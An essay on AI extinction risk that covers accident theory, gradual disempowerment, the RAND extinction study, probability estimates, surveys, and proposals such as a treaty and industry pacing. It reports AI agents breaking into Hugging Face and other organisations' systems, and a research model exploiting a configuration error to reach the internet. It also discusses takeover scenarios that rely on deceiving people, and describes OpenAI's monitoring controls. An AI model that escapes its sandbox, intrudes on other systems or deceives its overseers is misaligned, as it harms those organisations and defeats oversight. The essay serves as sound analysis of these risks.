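In January 1986 engineers at the company that made the space shuttle's booster rockets advised against launching Challenger in cold weather, because the cold stiffened the rubber seals in the boosters. NASA officials objected, and the company's managers overruled their engineers. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board. Seals had been damaged on earlier flights, and each safe return had made the damage seem more acceptable. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the "normalisation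 of deviance".

Three months later, operators at the Chernobyl nuclear power station ran a delayed safety test at night with several safety systems switched off. When they pressed the emergency shutdown button, a flaw in the control rods briefly made the reaction stronger, and the reactor exploded. Soviet designers had known about the flaw for years, but nobody had properly warned the operators.

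The American sociologist Charles Perrow argued in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents* that some technologies will produce disasters however hard people try to prevent them. These systems are complex, so that small failures combine in ways nobody foresaw, and "tightly coupled", so that one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, while a university is complex, but people there usually have time to fix a problem before it causes others. In systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, Perrow thought, extra safety devices may make things worse because they add parts that can interact.

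Large groups of AI agents fit this description well. At OpenAI, a message board that nobody had planned led to the attack on Hugging Face within days. Staff had let an earlier run with a similar board continue, which looks a lot like the normalisation of deviance. According to Nairametrics, days after OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic said that three versions of Claude had broken into the systems of three organisations during hacking tests, after a configuration error gave them internet access. Two rival companies had similar accidents, so unusual carelessness by one team does not explain them both.

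Perrow was probably too pessimistic about how well organisations can prevent accidents. Researchers at Berkeley studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, and found that constant training and a willingness to listen to junior staff kept serious accidents rare. Passenger flights are complex and leave little room for error, yet they have become extremely safe. But airlines and regulators learned how to make them safe by investigating many crashes, none of which threatened humanity. An organisation that built a superintelligence might not be able to learn this way, because its worst mistake could threaten humanity.

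### Harms that make one another worse

A catastrophe might also build up from many smaller harms. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this "accumulative" risk and contrasts it with the usual "decisive" picture, in which a superintelligence destroys humanity in one abrupt event. In the accumulative picture, harms such as disinformation, surveillance, cyberattacks and lost jobs gradually weaken the institutions people depend on, until a shock that a healthy society would have survived causes an "unrecoverable collapse". Kasirzadeh thinks this view could reconcile people who worry about extinction with those who worry about AI's present harms, since those harms could be early steps towards catastrophe.

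*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (2025), by the Oxford philosopher Bales, describes how such harms could interact. A polycrisis is a set of crises that do more damage together than they would separately. Bales assumes that no single actor dominates the world, that change stays slow enough for people to follow, and that nobody builds an AI with an insatiable goal. His argument therefore does not depend on Yudkowsky's.

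He suggests four ways AI could damage a society's ability to solve its problems. Unemployment and inequality could cause unrest and weaken the state. Repeated emergencies could use up money and attention, as covid did in Britain. Rich people could protect themselves from the worst effects and lose interest in fixing them. Disinformation could prevent people from agreeing on what was wrong. A society weakened in any of these ways would cope less well with the next cyberattack or epidemic.

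These effects can multiply damage without making it unlimited. As in Fermi's reactor, the process keeps growing only if each round is at least as large as the one before. If each harm causes another half as large, the total is only twice the original. Societies also repair damage between rounds, and some harms prompt useful reforms. Bales acknowledges that a dramatic accident might lead to better regulation, but he deliberately focuses on cases where things go badly. He shows that a polycrisis is possible but does not try to show how likely it is.

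### Losing control without a takeover

Jan Kulveit, David Krueger and four colleagues made a related argument in their 2025 paper *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI did most of this work, institutions could prosper while neglecting the people they are supposed to serve.

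Competition could lead to catastrophe without anyone planning it. AI might do a job better or more cheaply than a person, and Bales points out that companies and governments that refused to hand decisions over to AI might lose to those that did so. Even perfectly obedient AI systems might leave most people worse off, because each would serve its owner's narrow interests or pursue something easy to measure, such as national income, at the expense of well-being. Russell's worry about whatever the objective leaves out would then apply to a whole society.

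Oil-rich states offer a partial comparison. Governments funded by oil depend less on taxpayers, and many of them give their citizens little say. But Norway found oil after it had become a stable democracy, and it stayed one. That suggests people could keep their influence if they secured it in law, through ownership and voting rights, before AI made their labour unnecessary.

### Would the damage be permanent?

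Societies have recovered from terrible combinations of disasters. Between 1914 and 1945, Europe went through two world wars, an influenza pandemic, a depression and several murderous dictatorships, some of which helped cause others. Within a generation, Western Europe was richer and freer than it had ever been. Weak institutions can explain why a society collapses, but for Kasirzadeh's hypothesis to hold, there must also be a reason why the survivors could never rebuild.

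Bales offers three possible reasons, which he calls speculative. A small group might gain so much power that nobody could remove it. People might hand most decisions to competing AI systems and be unable to take them back. Or AI systems might seize power deliberately, which would be easier in a society that was already in chaos and had given them control of its weapons and infrastructure. The first and third are the dangers of dictatorship and takeover. A polycrisis would make both more likely, so it would be what Ord calls a risk factor.

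The second is the most distinctive, and gradual disempowerment is the best reason to think it could last. Strikes and tax revolts work because rulers need people, so they would achieve much less once AI did most of the work.

However, a slow process gives people time to notice it, and obedient AI advisers could warn them. As long as AI systems follow orders and elections decide who gives those orders, voters can demand that people take back control of important decisions. Voters might hesitate if doing so would leave their country poorer or weaker than its rivals. This is the two-company game on a larger scale. A gradual loss of control would most plausibly become permanent if it ended in a dictatorship or an AI takeover, or if every country remained too afraid of the others to be the first to reverse it.

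## How likely is human extinction from AI, and can anyone know?

About 8.3 billion people live on Earth, some on remote islands and in isolated valleys. A disaster that killed 99% of them would be by far the worst in history, yet 83 million people would survive. The claim that AI could kill everyone therefore needs more support than the claim that it could kill billions.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) lists the steps that an argument that AI could cause human extinction has to cover. Something must go wrong with AI or its use and have serious effects in the real world. The effects must spread widely, people must fail to stop them, and the result must be a catastrophe for civilisation as a whole. Then the survivors must fail to recover. Each step needs its own evidence. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, supports only the early steps, because the company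 shut the agents out within days.

Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish extinction from permanent collapse and from the permanent loss of human influence. They do not estimate how likely any of the three is.

### Nuclear war, disease and heat

In 2025 the research organisation RAND published a study of whether AI could cause human extinction. Its lead author, the physical scientist Michael Vermeer, describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They then tried to disprove it by examining whether AI could cause extinction through nuclear war, engineered disease or climate change. They considered only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try.

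They found no plausible way for an AI to cause human extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if it launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, people are too numerous and too widely scattered for the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter to kill them all. This is consistent with the estimate by Xia, Robock and colleagues that a full-scale nuclear war could kill more than five billion people, which would leave about three billion alive.

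Disease was harder to dismiss, and the RAND team could neither determine whether it was a likely route to extinction nor rule it out, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). A pathogen that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. Some communities would also isolate themselves once they understood the danger, so an AI would have to reach them in some other way.

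Ordinary climate change would not kill everyone, because people could move towards the poles. But the team concluded that someone could make the whole planet uninhabitable by deliberately releasing enough of certain industrial gases, which warm it far more than carbon dioxide does. They accepted that this might refute their hypothesis. However, the release would take a huge industrial effort that escaped international monitoring, and they could not say what AI would contribute.

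An attacker might also combine methods, so that no single method would have to kill everyone. A small population that survived the first catastrophe might not survive a later natural disaster. Both points make the result on nuclear weapons less reassuring.

In all three scenarios, Vermeer's team thought an AI would fail unless it had four things:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat
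- the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they helped it and did not discover the plan
- the ability to keep running without people to maintain it

The last of these is a particularly strong protection at present. AI depends on power stations, chip factories and data centres that need many workers, so a pandemic that killed those workers would soon shut down the AI too.

The first requirement, that the AI has the objective of causing extinction, is more doubtful. Vermeer says none of the scenarios could happen by accident, which seems right for the three he studied. But the AI that Yudkowsky and Soares fear could cause extinction without that objective, simply by using the things people need to live. Humans have wiped out many species by clearing forests, without intending to. RAND's result does not cover an AI that already controlled much of the world's industry and was indifferent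 to its effects on people.

### Doubts about the physical steps

Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University with a doctorate in microbiology, thinks the camp underestimates how difficult biology is. In a CNN report that Scripps News carried in September 2026, he compared building a pathogen to assembling Lego without instructions, where one misplaced piece ruins the model. If a computer could design biology that worked, he said, inventing new drugs would be easy. He added that information about chemical weapons has long been public, yet such weapons are rare because laws and supply controls work well.

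Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, which publishes scenarios of how AI might develop, replied that scientists already ask AI which experiments to run, and that a much more intelligent system could trick one into making and releasing a virus. Soares suggested that an AI might use an automated laboratory. Larsen and Soares explain how an AI might get the physical work done, but they do not address Xing's main point, that most attempts would fail even with capable people or machines doing the work. A patient AI could, however, keep trying for longer than most terrorists.

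Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, made a similar point about nuclear weapons. Their control systems have no connection to the public internet, and engineers build them to much stricter standards than ordinary software. She noted that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities, had to get in on a USB drive. Stuxnet also shows that an attacker can reach a disconnected system with human help. Herbert Lin, a security scholar at Stanford, complained that very few people in AI know anything about nuclear weapons.

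Soares also worries about robots that could build power plants, factories and more robots. These would remove the fourth obstacle on RAND's list, because an AI would no longer need human workers. Such robots are still a long way off. Elon Musk, who wants to build them in vast numbers, has repeatedly missed his own target dates for selling the Optimus robot.

Soares's more general answer is that the details hardly matter, because a superintelligence could start with almost nothing and invent better weapons instead of taking over existing ones. Russell made the same argument to AFP, in the interview that Prothom Alo published, by saying that chimpanzees probably couldn't list all the ways humans could wipe them out. Xing calls this kind of argument "handwaving" and says lawmakers need a chain of physical evidence.

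Russell is right that there could be a method of causing human extinction that nobody has thought of. But this possibility does not show that such a method exists, and critics could not refute the argument by naming obstacles, since an unknown method might avoid them. Chimpanzees are also a mixed precedent, because humans have endangered them, mostly by taking over their forests, but have not wiped them out, and some people work hard to protect them.

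### A disaster that keeps trying

RAND's figures for survivors are most reassuring if the catastrophe happens once and nothing then pursues the people who are left, as with an asteroid strike. Europe's population eventually recovered after the Black Death killed perhaps a third or more of it.

A hostile AI that killed 99% of people could attack again. The first attack would leave about 83 million survivors, a second equally deadly one would leave 830,000, and after five there would be, on average, fewer than one. The later attacks would probably be harder, since the survivors would be the best hidden and the most careful. But the AI could also learn from each attack, watch for signs of recovery and stop people from rebuilding the industry they would need to fight back.

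Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply to the RAND study, argues that if people lose control of an AI, they will probably never regain it, and the AI would then have billions of years to carry out its plans. An AI that still needed human workers could therefore wait until people had built enough robots to replace them.

This argument applies only after a permanent loss of control. Until then, delay may help people, who can investigate, revoke an AI's access and improve their defences, as Hugging Face did. The argument also makes extinction and permanent disempowerment harder to separate. If an AI could keep humanity helpless for ever, whether anyone survived would depend on the AI's goals, and the difficulty of killing 8.3 billion people would offer little protection.

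### Multiplying six steps

The best-known attempt to calculate the risk focuses on that loss of control. In 2021 Joe Carlsmith, then an analyst at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, divided the argument into six premises, gave each a probability assuming the earlier ones were true, and multiplied the probabilities.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070, people can build AI agents with very powerful abilities that plan and understand strategy, at a reasonable cost | 65% | 65% |
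| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that people would still want to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

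Carlsmith's 5% estimate includes takeovers that leave people alive, so his probability of extinction by this route would be lower. It leaves out misuse and war between humans. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* quotes him calling the estimate "highly-unstable". The commenter thought it far too low, because a 5% chance of catastrophe means being 95% confident that there will be none. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used the same premises and got 3%, then 4%. He wrote in the Alignment Newsletter that these differences were tiny compared with the overall uncertainty.

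A year later Carlsmith raised his figure to more than 10%, according to *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*, a summary of his report. A reader in 2026 could come close to that figure by raising only the probabilities of the first two premises, since companies are already building increasingly capable agents and earning money from them. Treating both premises as certain and leaving the other four probabilities unchanged gives 9.9%.

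The middle three premises affect the risk estimate most, and people know least about them. Keeping Carlsmith's probabilities for the other premises, the risk is 0.4% if each of these three has a probability of 20%, and 25% if each has a probability of 80%.

Soares objected that multiplying steps in this way makes catastrophe look too unlikely, because it assumes disaster needs many things to happen when there may be many ways for it to happen. Three independent routes with a 5% chance each would give a total risk of 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* makes a related objection, that Carlsmith asks what must go wrong when he might have asked what must go right. If safety requires five things, such as a reliable method of alignment and its use by every leading developer, and each has an 80% chance given the earlier ones, the chance of getting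 all five is only about 33%. Two analysts can therefore both choose moderate-looking numbers and reach opposite conclusions, if one starts from catastrophe and the other from safety.

The usual reply is that people find detailed stories more likely than they should. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the coming year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two superpowers would break off relations. The second group gave the higher probability, although both events together can't be more likely than the break in relations alone. Yudkowsky himself described this experiment as a warning in another chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*. A vivid story such as the one about Sable may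 mislead its readers in the same way, and multiplying the probabilities of its steps is a good way to resist this effect.

Both biases are real, and they have opposite effects. It makes sense to multiply the probabilities of the steps within each route and then combine the routes, but the evidence for each probability is still missing. Davila Montenegro (2026), in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, also warns that the uncertainties may be linked. For instance, someone who is wrong about how hard alignment is will probably be wrong about several premises.

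### What surveys find

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes a survey of AI researchers by the group AI Impacts. In October 2023, 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and in a leading journal answered it. The answers predate most of the progress that now worries people, so they are mainly of historical interest.

A year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had held a tournament for 169 people. Eighty-nine were superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events, and the rest were experts on various dangers. In the tournament, extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left. A third group, 59 leading figures in AI safety and existential risk, answered a survey before a summit on the subject in February 2026.

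| Who answered | Event | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same, because people are unable to control AI | 10% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 | 2.1% |
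| AI experts, 2022 | AI kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 | 12% |
| Summit guests, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% |

The first two rows cannot both be right, because extinction through loss of control is one way for AI to cause extinction and so can't be more likely than extinction from AI overall. Different researchers answered each question, and the mention of losing control apparently made the outcome easier to imagine. Grace and colleagues found that between 38% and 51% of researchers, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

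The same survey shows an even larger effect on dates. Researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but for every *occupation* the date was 2116. Even among the 68% of researchers who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, nearly half gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

Who is surveyed matters as much as how the question is worded. One commenter on the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* points out that AI ethicists who reject the camp's outlook are unlikely to attend a summit on existential security. People who think AI might kill everyone are also more likely to make a career of preventing it. The summit's median of 25% therefore reflects the views of the camp's leaders, not those of experts in general. Medians also hide a lot of disagreement. Another commenter calculated that the middle 90% of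 answers in the 2022 tournament ran from less than one in a million to 37%.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares both groups' forecasts with the outcomes of the 38 tournament questions, out of 172, that had answers by 2025. Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by then, and experts 8.6%. Across all the resolved questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate, and neither did better than a simple rule that nothing would change. Forecasters' accuracy was almost unrelated to how dangerous they thought AI was.

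The superforecasters' low estimate of extinction risk is less persuasive if it depended on slow progress in AI. But they could still be right about what fast AI would do, even though they misjudged how fast AI would advance. The institute's newest published results, from a survey of a different panel in April and May 2026, illustrate the difference between forecasting AI's speed and forecasting its effects. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. The institute defined this as AI that beats nine out of ten professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times their cost.

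Since 2025, superforecasters had also raised their expectations of AI's importance by more than experts had. On average, they gave an 8.5% chance that its impact would be comparable to the rise of humans by 2040, compared with 11% among experts. The survey's published highlights include no estimate of extinction risk. If the tournament's 0.38% estimate still held alongside an 80% chance of such AI, the risk once the AI existed would be less than half a percent. Someone could believe both numbers, but they would need to be quite confident that people could control the AI.

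### What Hinton, Hubinger and Amodei said

Individual estimates attract more attention than surveys, and reporters often compare them side by side even though they refer to different events. In September 2026, Hubinger put the chance that AI will kill all humans within ten years at "greater than 10%". According to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*, this is his personal view, not Anthropic's, and he considers the risk from current models low. He worries about superintelligence that arises when AI improves itself.

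Hinton backed the 10% figure on the BBC on 9 September when asked about the same event, though he said in the same answer that "nobody knows how to estimate it", as NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026) reports. He also said it would be foolish to put the chance at only 1%, and that he had once thought the catastrophe might come in 30 to 50 years but now thought it might come in ten or less, according to *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. On CNN he had called such probabilities a "wild guess", International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) notes. It is hard to see how he can rule out 1% if nobody knows how to make the estimate.

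At an Axios event in 2025, Amodei gave a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly", according to Hindustan Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?*. That could include a permanent dictatorship or a terrible war, and he set no date, yet the figure is often quoted as a forecast of extinction.

Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher who has written a book about prediction, takes the spread of such numbers as a sign that "we are clueless". The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) gives as examples the tournament's 0.38% and 2.1%, and a 30.5% chance from nine other forecasters. Those nine were estimating the chance that AI would kill most of humanity by 2200, a century later than the date used in the tournament. The different dates and events explain some of the spread, but probably not all of it. Even so, Véliz suspects that the superforecasters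 are closer to the truth, so she does not seem to think all guesses are equally bad.

### Can anyone test the claim?

Khlaaf gave CNN a more basic objection: "Scientific claims require falsifiability precisely to avoid the nature of religious arguments." A falsifiable claim is one that some possible observation would prove wrong. Hussein Abbass, a computing professor at UNSW Canberra, told AFP that the percentages were "absolutely unscientific", though he still wants governments to regulate AI.

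They are right that the percentages are almost impossible to check, since nobody could check them after extinction and survival would be only weak evidence. Suppose someone in 2026 finds two forecasts equally credible, a 10% chance and a 0.1% chance that AI kills everyone within ten years. If people are still alive in 2036, this person's confidence in the 10% forecast should fall only from 50% to about 47%, because survival was likely under both forecasts.

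Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* presents the Manhattan Project's response to the fear of igniting the atmosphere as a better example. In 1942 Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated whether the reaction could produce energy faster than the air would lose it, and found that it could not. This is a good standard, but those physicists could calculate from well-tested laws, and nobody has comparable laws for predicting a superintelligence's goals or behavior.

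Masley (2026), in *AI safety “isn’t scientific” but that doesn’t matter much*, accepts that nobody can now test whether advanced AI threatens humanity's existence, but says the same of forecasts about a war with China and much of the theory of nuclear deterrence. Governments still have to plan for such wars. He also argues that AI risk is not unscientific in the way that a perpetual motion machine is, because the argument for it breaks no known law of nature. This is a fair defence of taking the argument seriously, but it does not justify any particular percentage for the likelihood of extinction.

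Parts of the argument are also easier to test than the conclusion. Yudkowsky and Soares would be wrong if someone built a superintelligence with present methods and people lived on indefinitely, but no one should run that test deliberately. Other predictions can be tested without a superintelligence. Researchers have already confirmed two of these, finding that training sometimes teaches systems to cheat and to break rules that get in their way.

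But these successes are weaker evidence for the camp's view than they might seem, because evidence favors one theory over another only when the two predict different things. Someone who expects AI to be an ordinary technology can also expect it to cheat on tests, since ordinary technologies have faults.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 22 people, some very worried about AI and others sceptical, to work together to find questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would most change their minds. The worried group put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. One of the best questions was whether independent testers would find that AI could copy itself, obtain resources and avoid being shut down. The institute expected the answer to close only about a twentieth of the gap between the groups. Neither group moved much towards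 the other during the project.

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) helps to explain why. The researchers used language models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast into facts, forecasts, definitions, claims about causes, and values. Two people checked the results for a sample of 30 speakers. When the researchers paired optimistic conclusions about existential risk with pessimistic ones, 82% of the pairs contradicted each other, compared with 37% for conclusions about jobs and 26% for those about human relationships.

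The guests mostly disagreed about what would happen next and what would cause it, and seldom about values or the facts of present AI. For example, Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both consider extinction unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology. But LeCun expects gradual progress in which people develop countermeasures as they always have, while Yampolskiy thinks a single failure to control a superintelligence could be final.

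Podcast guests are not a representative sample of experts, and the reasons they give in an interview may not be the ones that convinced them. Still, evidence can in principle settle disagreements about causes and forecasts. People can measure how quickly AI improves and whether countermeasures keep up, but they can't safely test whether humanity would recover from losing control of a superintelligence.

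## What does the camp want done, and what do its critics want instead?

Governments and companies have to act before anyone can settle these disagreements. The camp's proposals differ mainly in how many people must cooperate, which is how Yudkowsky sorted strategies in his 2008 chapter. A local strategy needs only one group with enough talent and money. A majoritarian strategy works if most people follow it, just as laws do a lot of good even though some people break them. A unanimous strategy requires everyone to cooperate, which Yudkowsky thought was hopeless because someone would eventually defect.

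He argued that one group can usually speed up a useful technology on its own, since raising $100 million is hard but much easier than changing world politics. Slowing down a dangerous technology requires a majority to cooperate, and giving it up altogether tends to require everyone. He therefore wanted one careful team to build a friendly superintelligence before anyone else built an unfriendly one.

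Yudkowsky no longer believes any team can do this with present methods. He now wants the whole world to stop, the kind of strategy he once called impossible. To make it possible, his institute proposes that two governments and their allies force everyone else to comply.

### A treaty to stop superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025), the institute's draft treaty, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only those two countries paused, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years.

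The treaty would limit the number of arithmetic operations anyone could use to train a model. It would also ban keeping more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The last column of the table shows how long the 16 chips would take to do the training if each performed 10¹⁵ useful operations a second.

| Operations used in training | Rule | Time on 16 chips |
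|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 10²² | No approval needed | Up to a week |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring | A week to two years |
| More than 10²⁴ | Banned | More than two years |

The ban would let people go on using existing models but stop anyone from training new ones on a scale already familiar in 2025. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, for example, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, enough to fall under the ban.

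Inspectors would look for existing chips through sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and spies. New chips would be easier to track because few companies can make them. At first, inspectors would also need to be on site at data centres to check that the chips were running permitted models and not training new ones.

These limits would soon fail if training methods kept improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. After four years, a model that once took 10²⁴ operations to train would take 1/81 as many, and 16 chips could train it in nine days. The treaty would therefore also ban research into more capable general AI, though not into uses such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues admit restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they think it is feasible here because only thousands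 or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and inspectors could interview them.

A country that broke the rules would face sanctions and then unspecified measures to disrupt its work. Yudkowsky was blunter in a 2023 essay for TIME, writing that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war. Someone who thinks superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone can accept that risk, but at a 1% chance it would be reasonable to think the treaty more dangerous than the technology.

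Governments could also abuse the power to track chips and researchers. Scher and colleagues accept this, but they expect worse if the race continues, because between one and ten people might control a superintelligence that obeyed its makers. That is a good reply if superintelligence is coming soon, but otherwise the treaty would create the surveillance without preventing anything.

The halt might last for decades, until researchers had a record of solving alignment problems over many years. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest using some of the time to make people more intelligent, so that they have a better chance of solving alignment. In 2008 Yudkowsky doubted that people could be made much more intelligent before AI arrived, and compared it to enlarging a bird until it could do the work of a Boeing 747. A halt would make this more realistic because AI development would be stopped in the meantime.

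Scher and colleagues concede that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty. Their draft mainly restricts training, but they warn that once AI could do much of the work of AI research, a treaty would also have to restrict the use of existing models. Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development by August 2026, so by their reasoning the world may now need a stricter treaty than the one they drafted.

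### Proof of safety before release

Prothom Alo reports that Russell wants governments to license AI as they do aviation, medicine and the water supply. He has also proposed "red lines" that no system may cross, such as copying itself without permission, breaking into other computers or helping people make biological weapons. Before releasing a system, developers would have to show that it would not cross these lines. This is a majoritarian strategy, since a country's laws can do good even if some developers elsewhere ignore them.

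The obvious objection is that nobody knows how to prove this about a language model. Testing can find failures much more easily than it can rule them out. To be 95% confident that a system crosses a line less than once in a million uses, testers would need about three million trials without a failure. Those trials would also have to resemble real use, and the result would mean little if the system could tell it was being tested.

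Applied strictly, Russell's rule would keep the most capable models off the market for years. He does not regard that as a fault, since a company that can't show its nuclear reactor is safe isn't allowed to run it, however hard the proof may be. The rule also improves on a fixed ban because it would stop restricting developers as soon as they could meet the standard.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face crossed one of Russell's lines when they broke into another company's computers. However, a rule about release would not have applied to the research model that most of them ran on, because OpenAI never meant to release it. To prevent such cases, regulators would also have to control training and testing inside AI companies.

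### Building it carefully

The leading companies build the most capable AI they can under their own safety frameworks, which specify the safeguards a model needs once it reaches certain abilities. They argue that somebody will build the technology anyway, and that researchers need powerful models to learn how to control them.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI decided that Astra, a model still in development, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reports that after this finding and the Hugging Face attack, the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold.

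OpenAI also isolated its research systems more strictly and expanded its monitoring. Detectors now checked the model's internal activity as it produced each fragment of text, and passed suspicious cases to AI investigators. If the investigators found a probable breach of an important security boundary, staff were expected to stop the work unless they could show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered.

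On 2 September, about two weeks after that announcement, an internal research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI halted training again and resumed on 1 October, according to Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. Later that month METR and Redwood Research reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

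These halts were expensive, so OpenAI's safety policy was more than advertising. But the company wrote the rules, judged whether it had met them and chose when to restart. Its new controls were still incomplete when the second model got out, which suggests the company resumed some of the work too early.

### The attempt to slow down together

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies published a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Metz and Ghaffary report in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that the signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Willison later counted 1,324 signatories.

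The petition's signatories wanted the world to have the means to slow down, and left open when to use them. They did not call for a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. Axios reports that OpenAI had helped with the wording. In its public response, however, the company said a slowdown would be needed "at some point in the future", according to CNA's *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*.

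In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) in early September, the lawmakers who sponsored three state AI safety laws called on the companies to agree on a common pace immediately. They thought coordination was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

Amodei published his own plan, "We Must Pace the Frontier", on 12 September. He said he had seen little sense in slowing down in 2023 because models then could not act coherently on their own. Now he feared that within six to 12 months a swarm like the one at Hugging Face "could be capable of taking over the entire internet" (AFP, *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree*, 2026). He thought an extra year or two before AI reached "critical levels" could greatly reduce the risk (Sharma, *From AI race to AI brakes*, 2026).

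His plan has three steps, which require more and more cooperation:

- Each company gives outside evaluators permanent access to its systems, much like that of its employees.
- Companies in the United States and other democracies coordinate their pace.
- Governments reach some agreement that includes China.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Musk and Hassabis also supported the plan.

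The second step may be illegal in the United States. Competition law restricts agreements between rivals to produce less or innovate more slowly, and existing exemptions for joint research give only partial protection, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that companies don't need to wait for an exemption or a new law to begin.

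On 18 September, four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make subscriptions worth less. They want to represent subscribers nationwide. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own. Their lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI "could kill us all" if private deals between powerful companies governed its safety.

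The plaintiffs rely heavily on public statements, and praising a rival's essay is not obviously the same as making a deal with the rival. But the lawsuit shows how competition law makes it harder for AI companies to stop racing. In the two-company game, both do better if each can trust the other to be careful. Lawfare quotes Anthropic as saying that it would expect to slow down or pause if its main rivals verifiably did so too. The law allows a company to slow down alone and risk falling behind, but it may forbid companies from agreeing to slow down together, which would reduce that risk.

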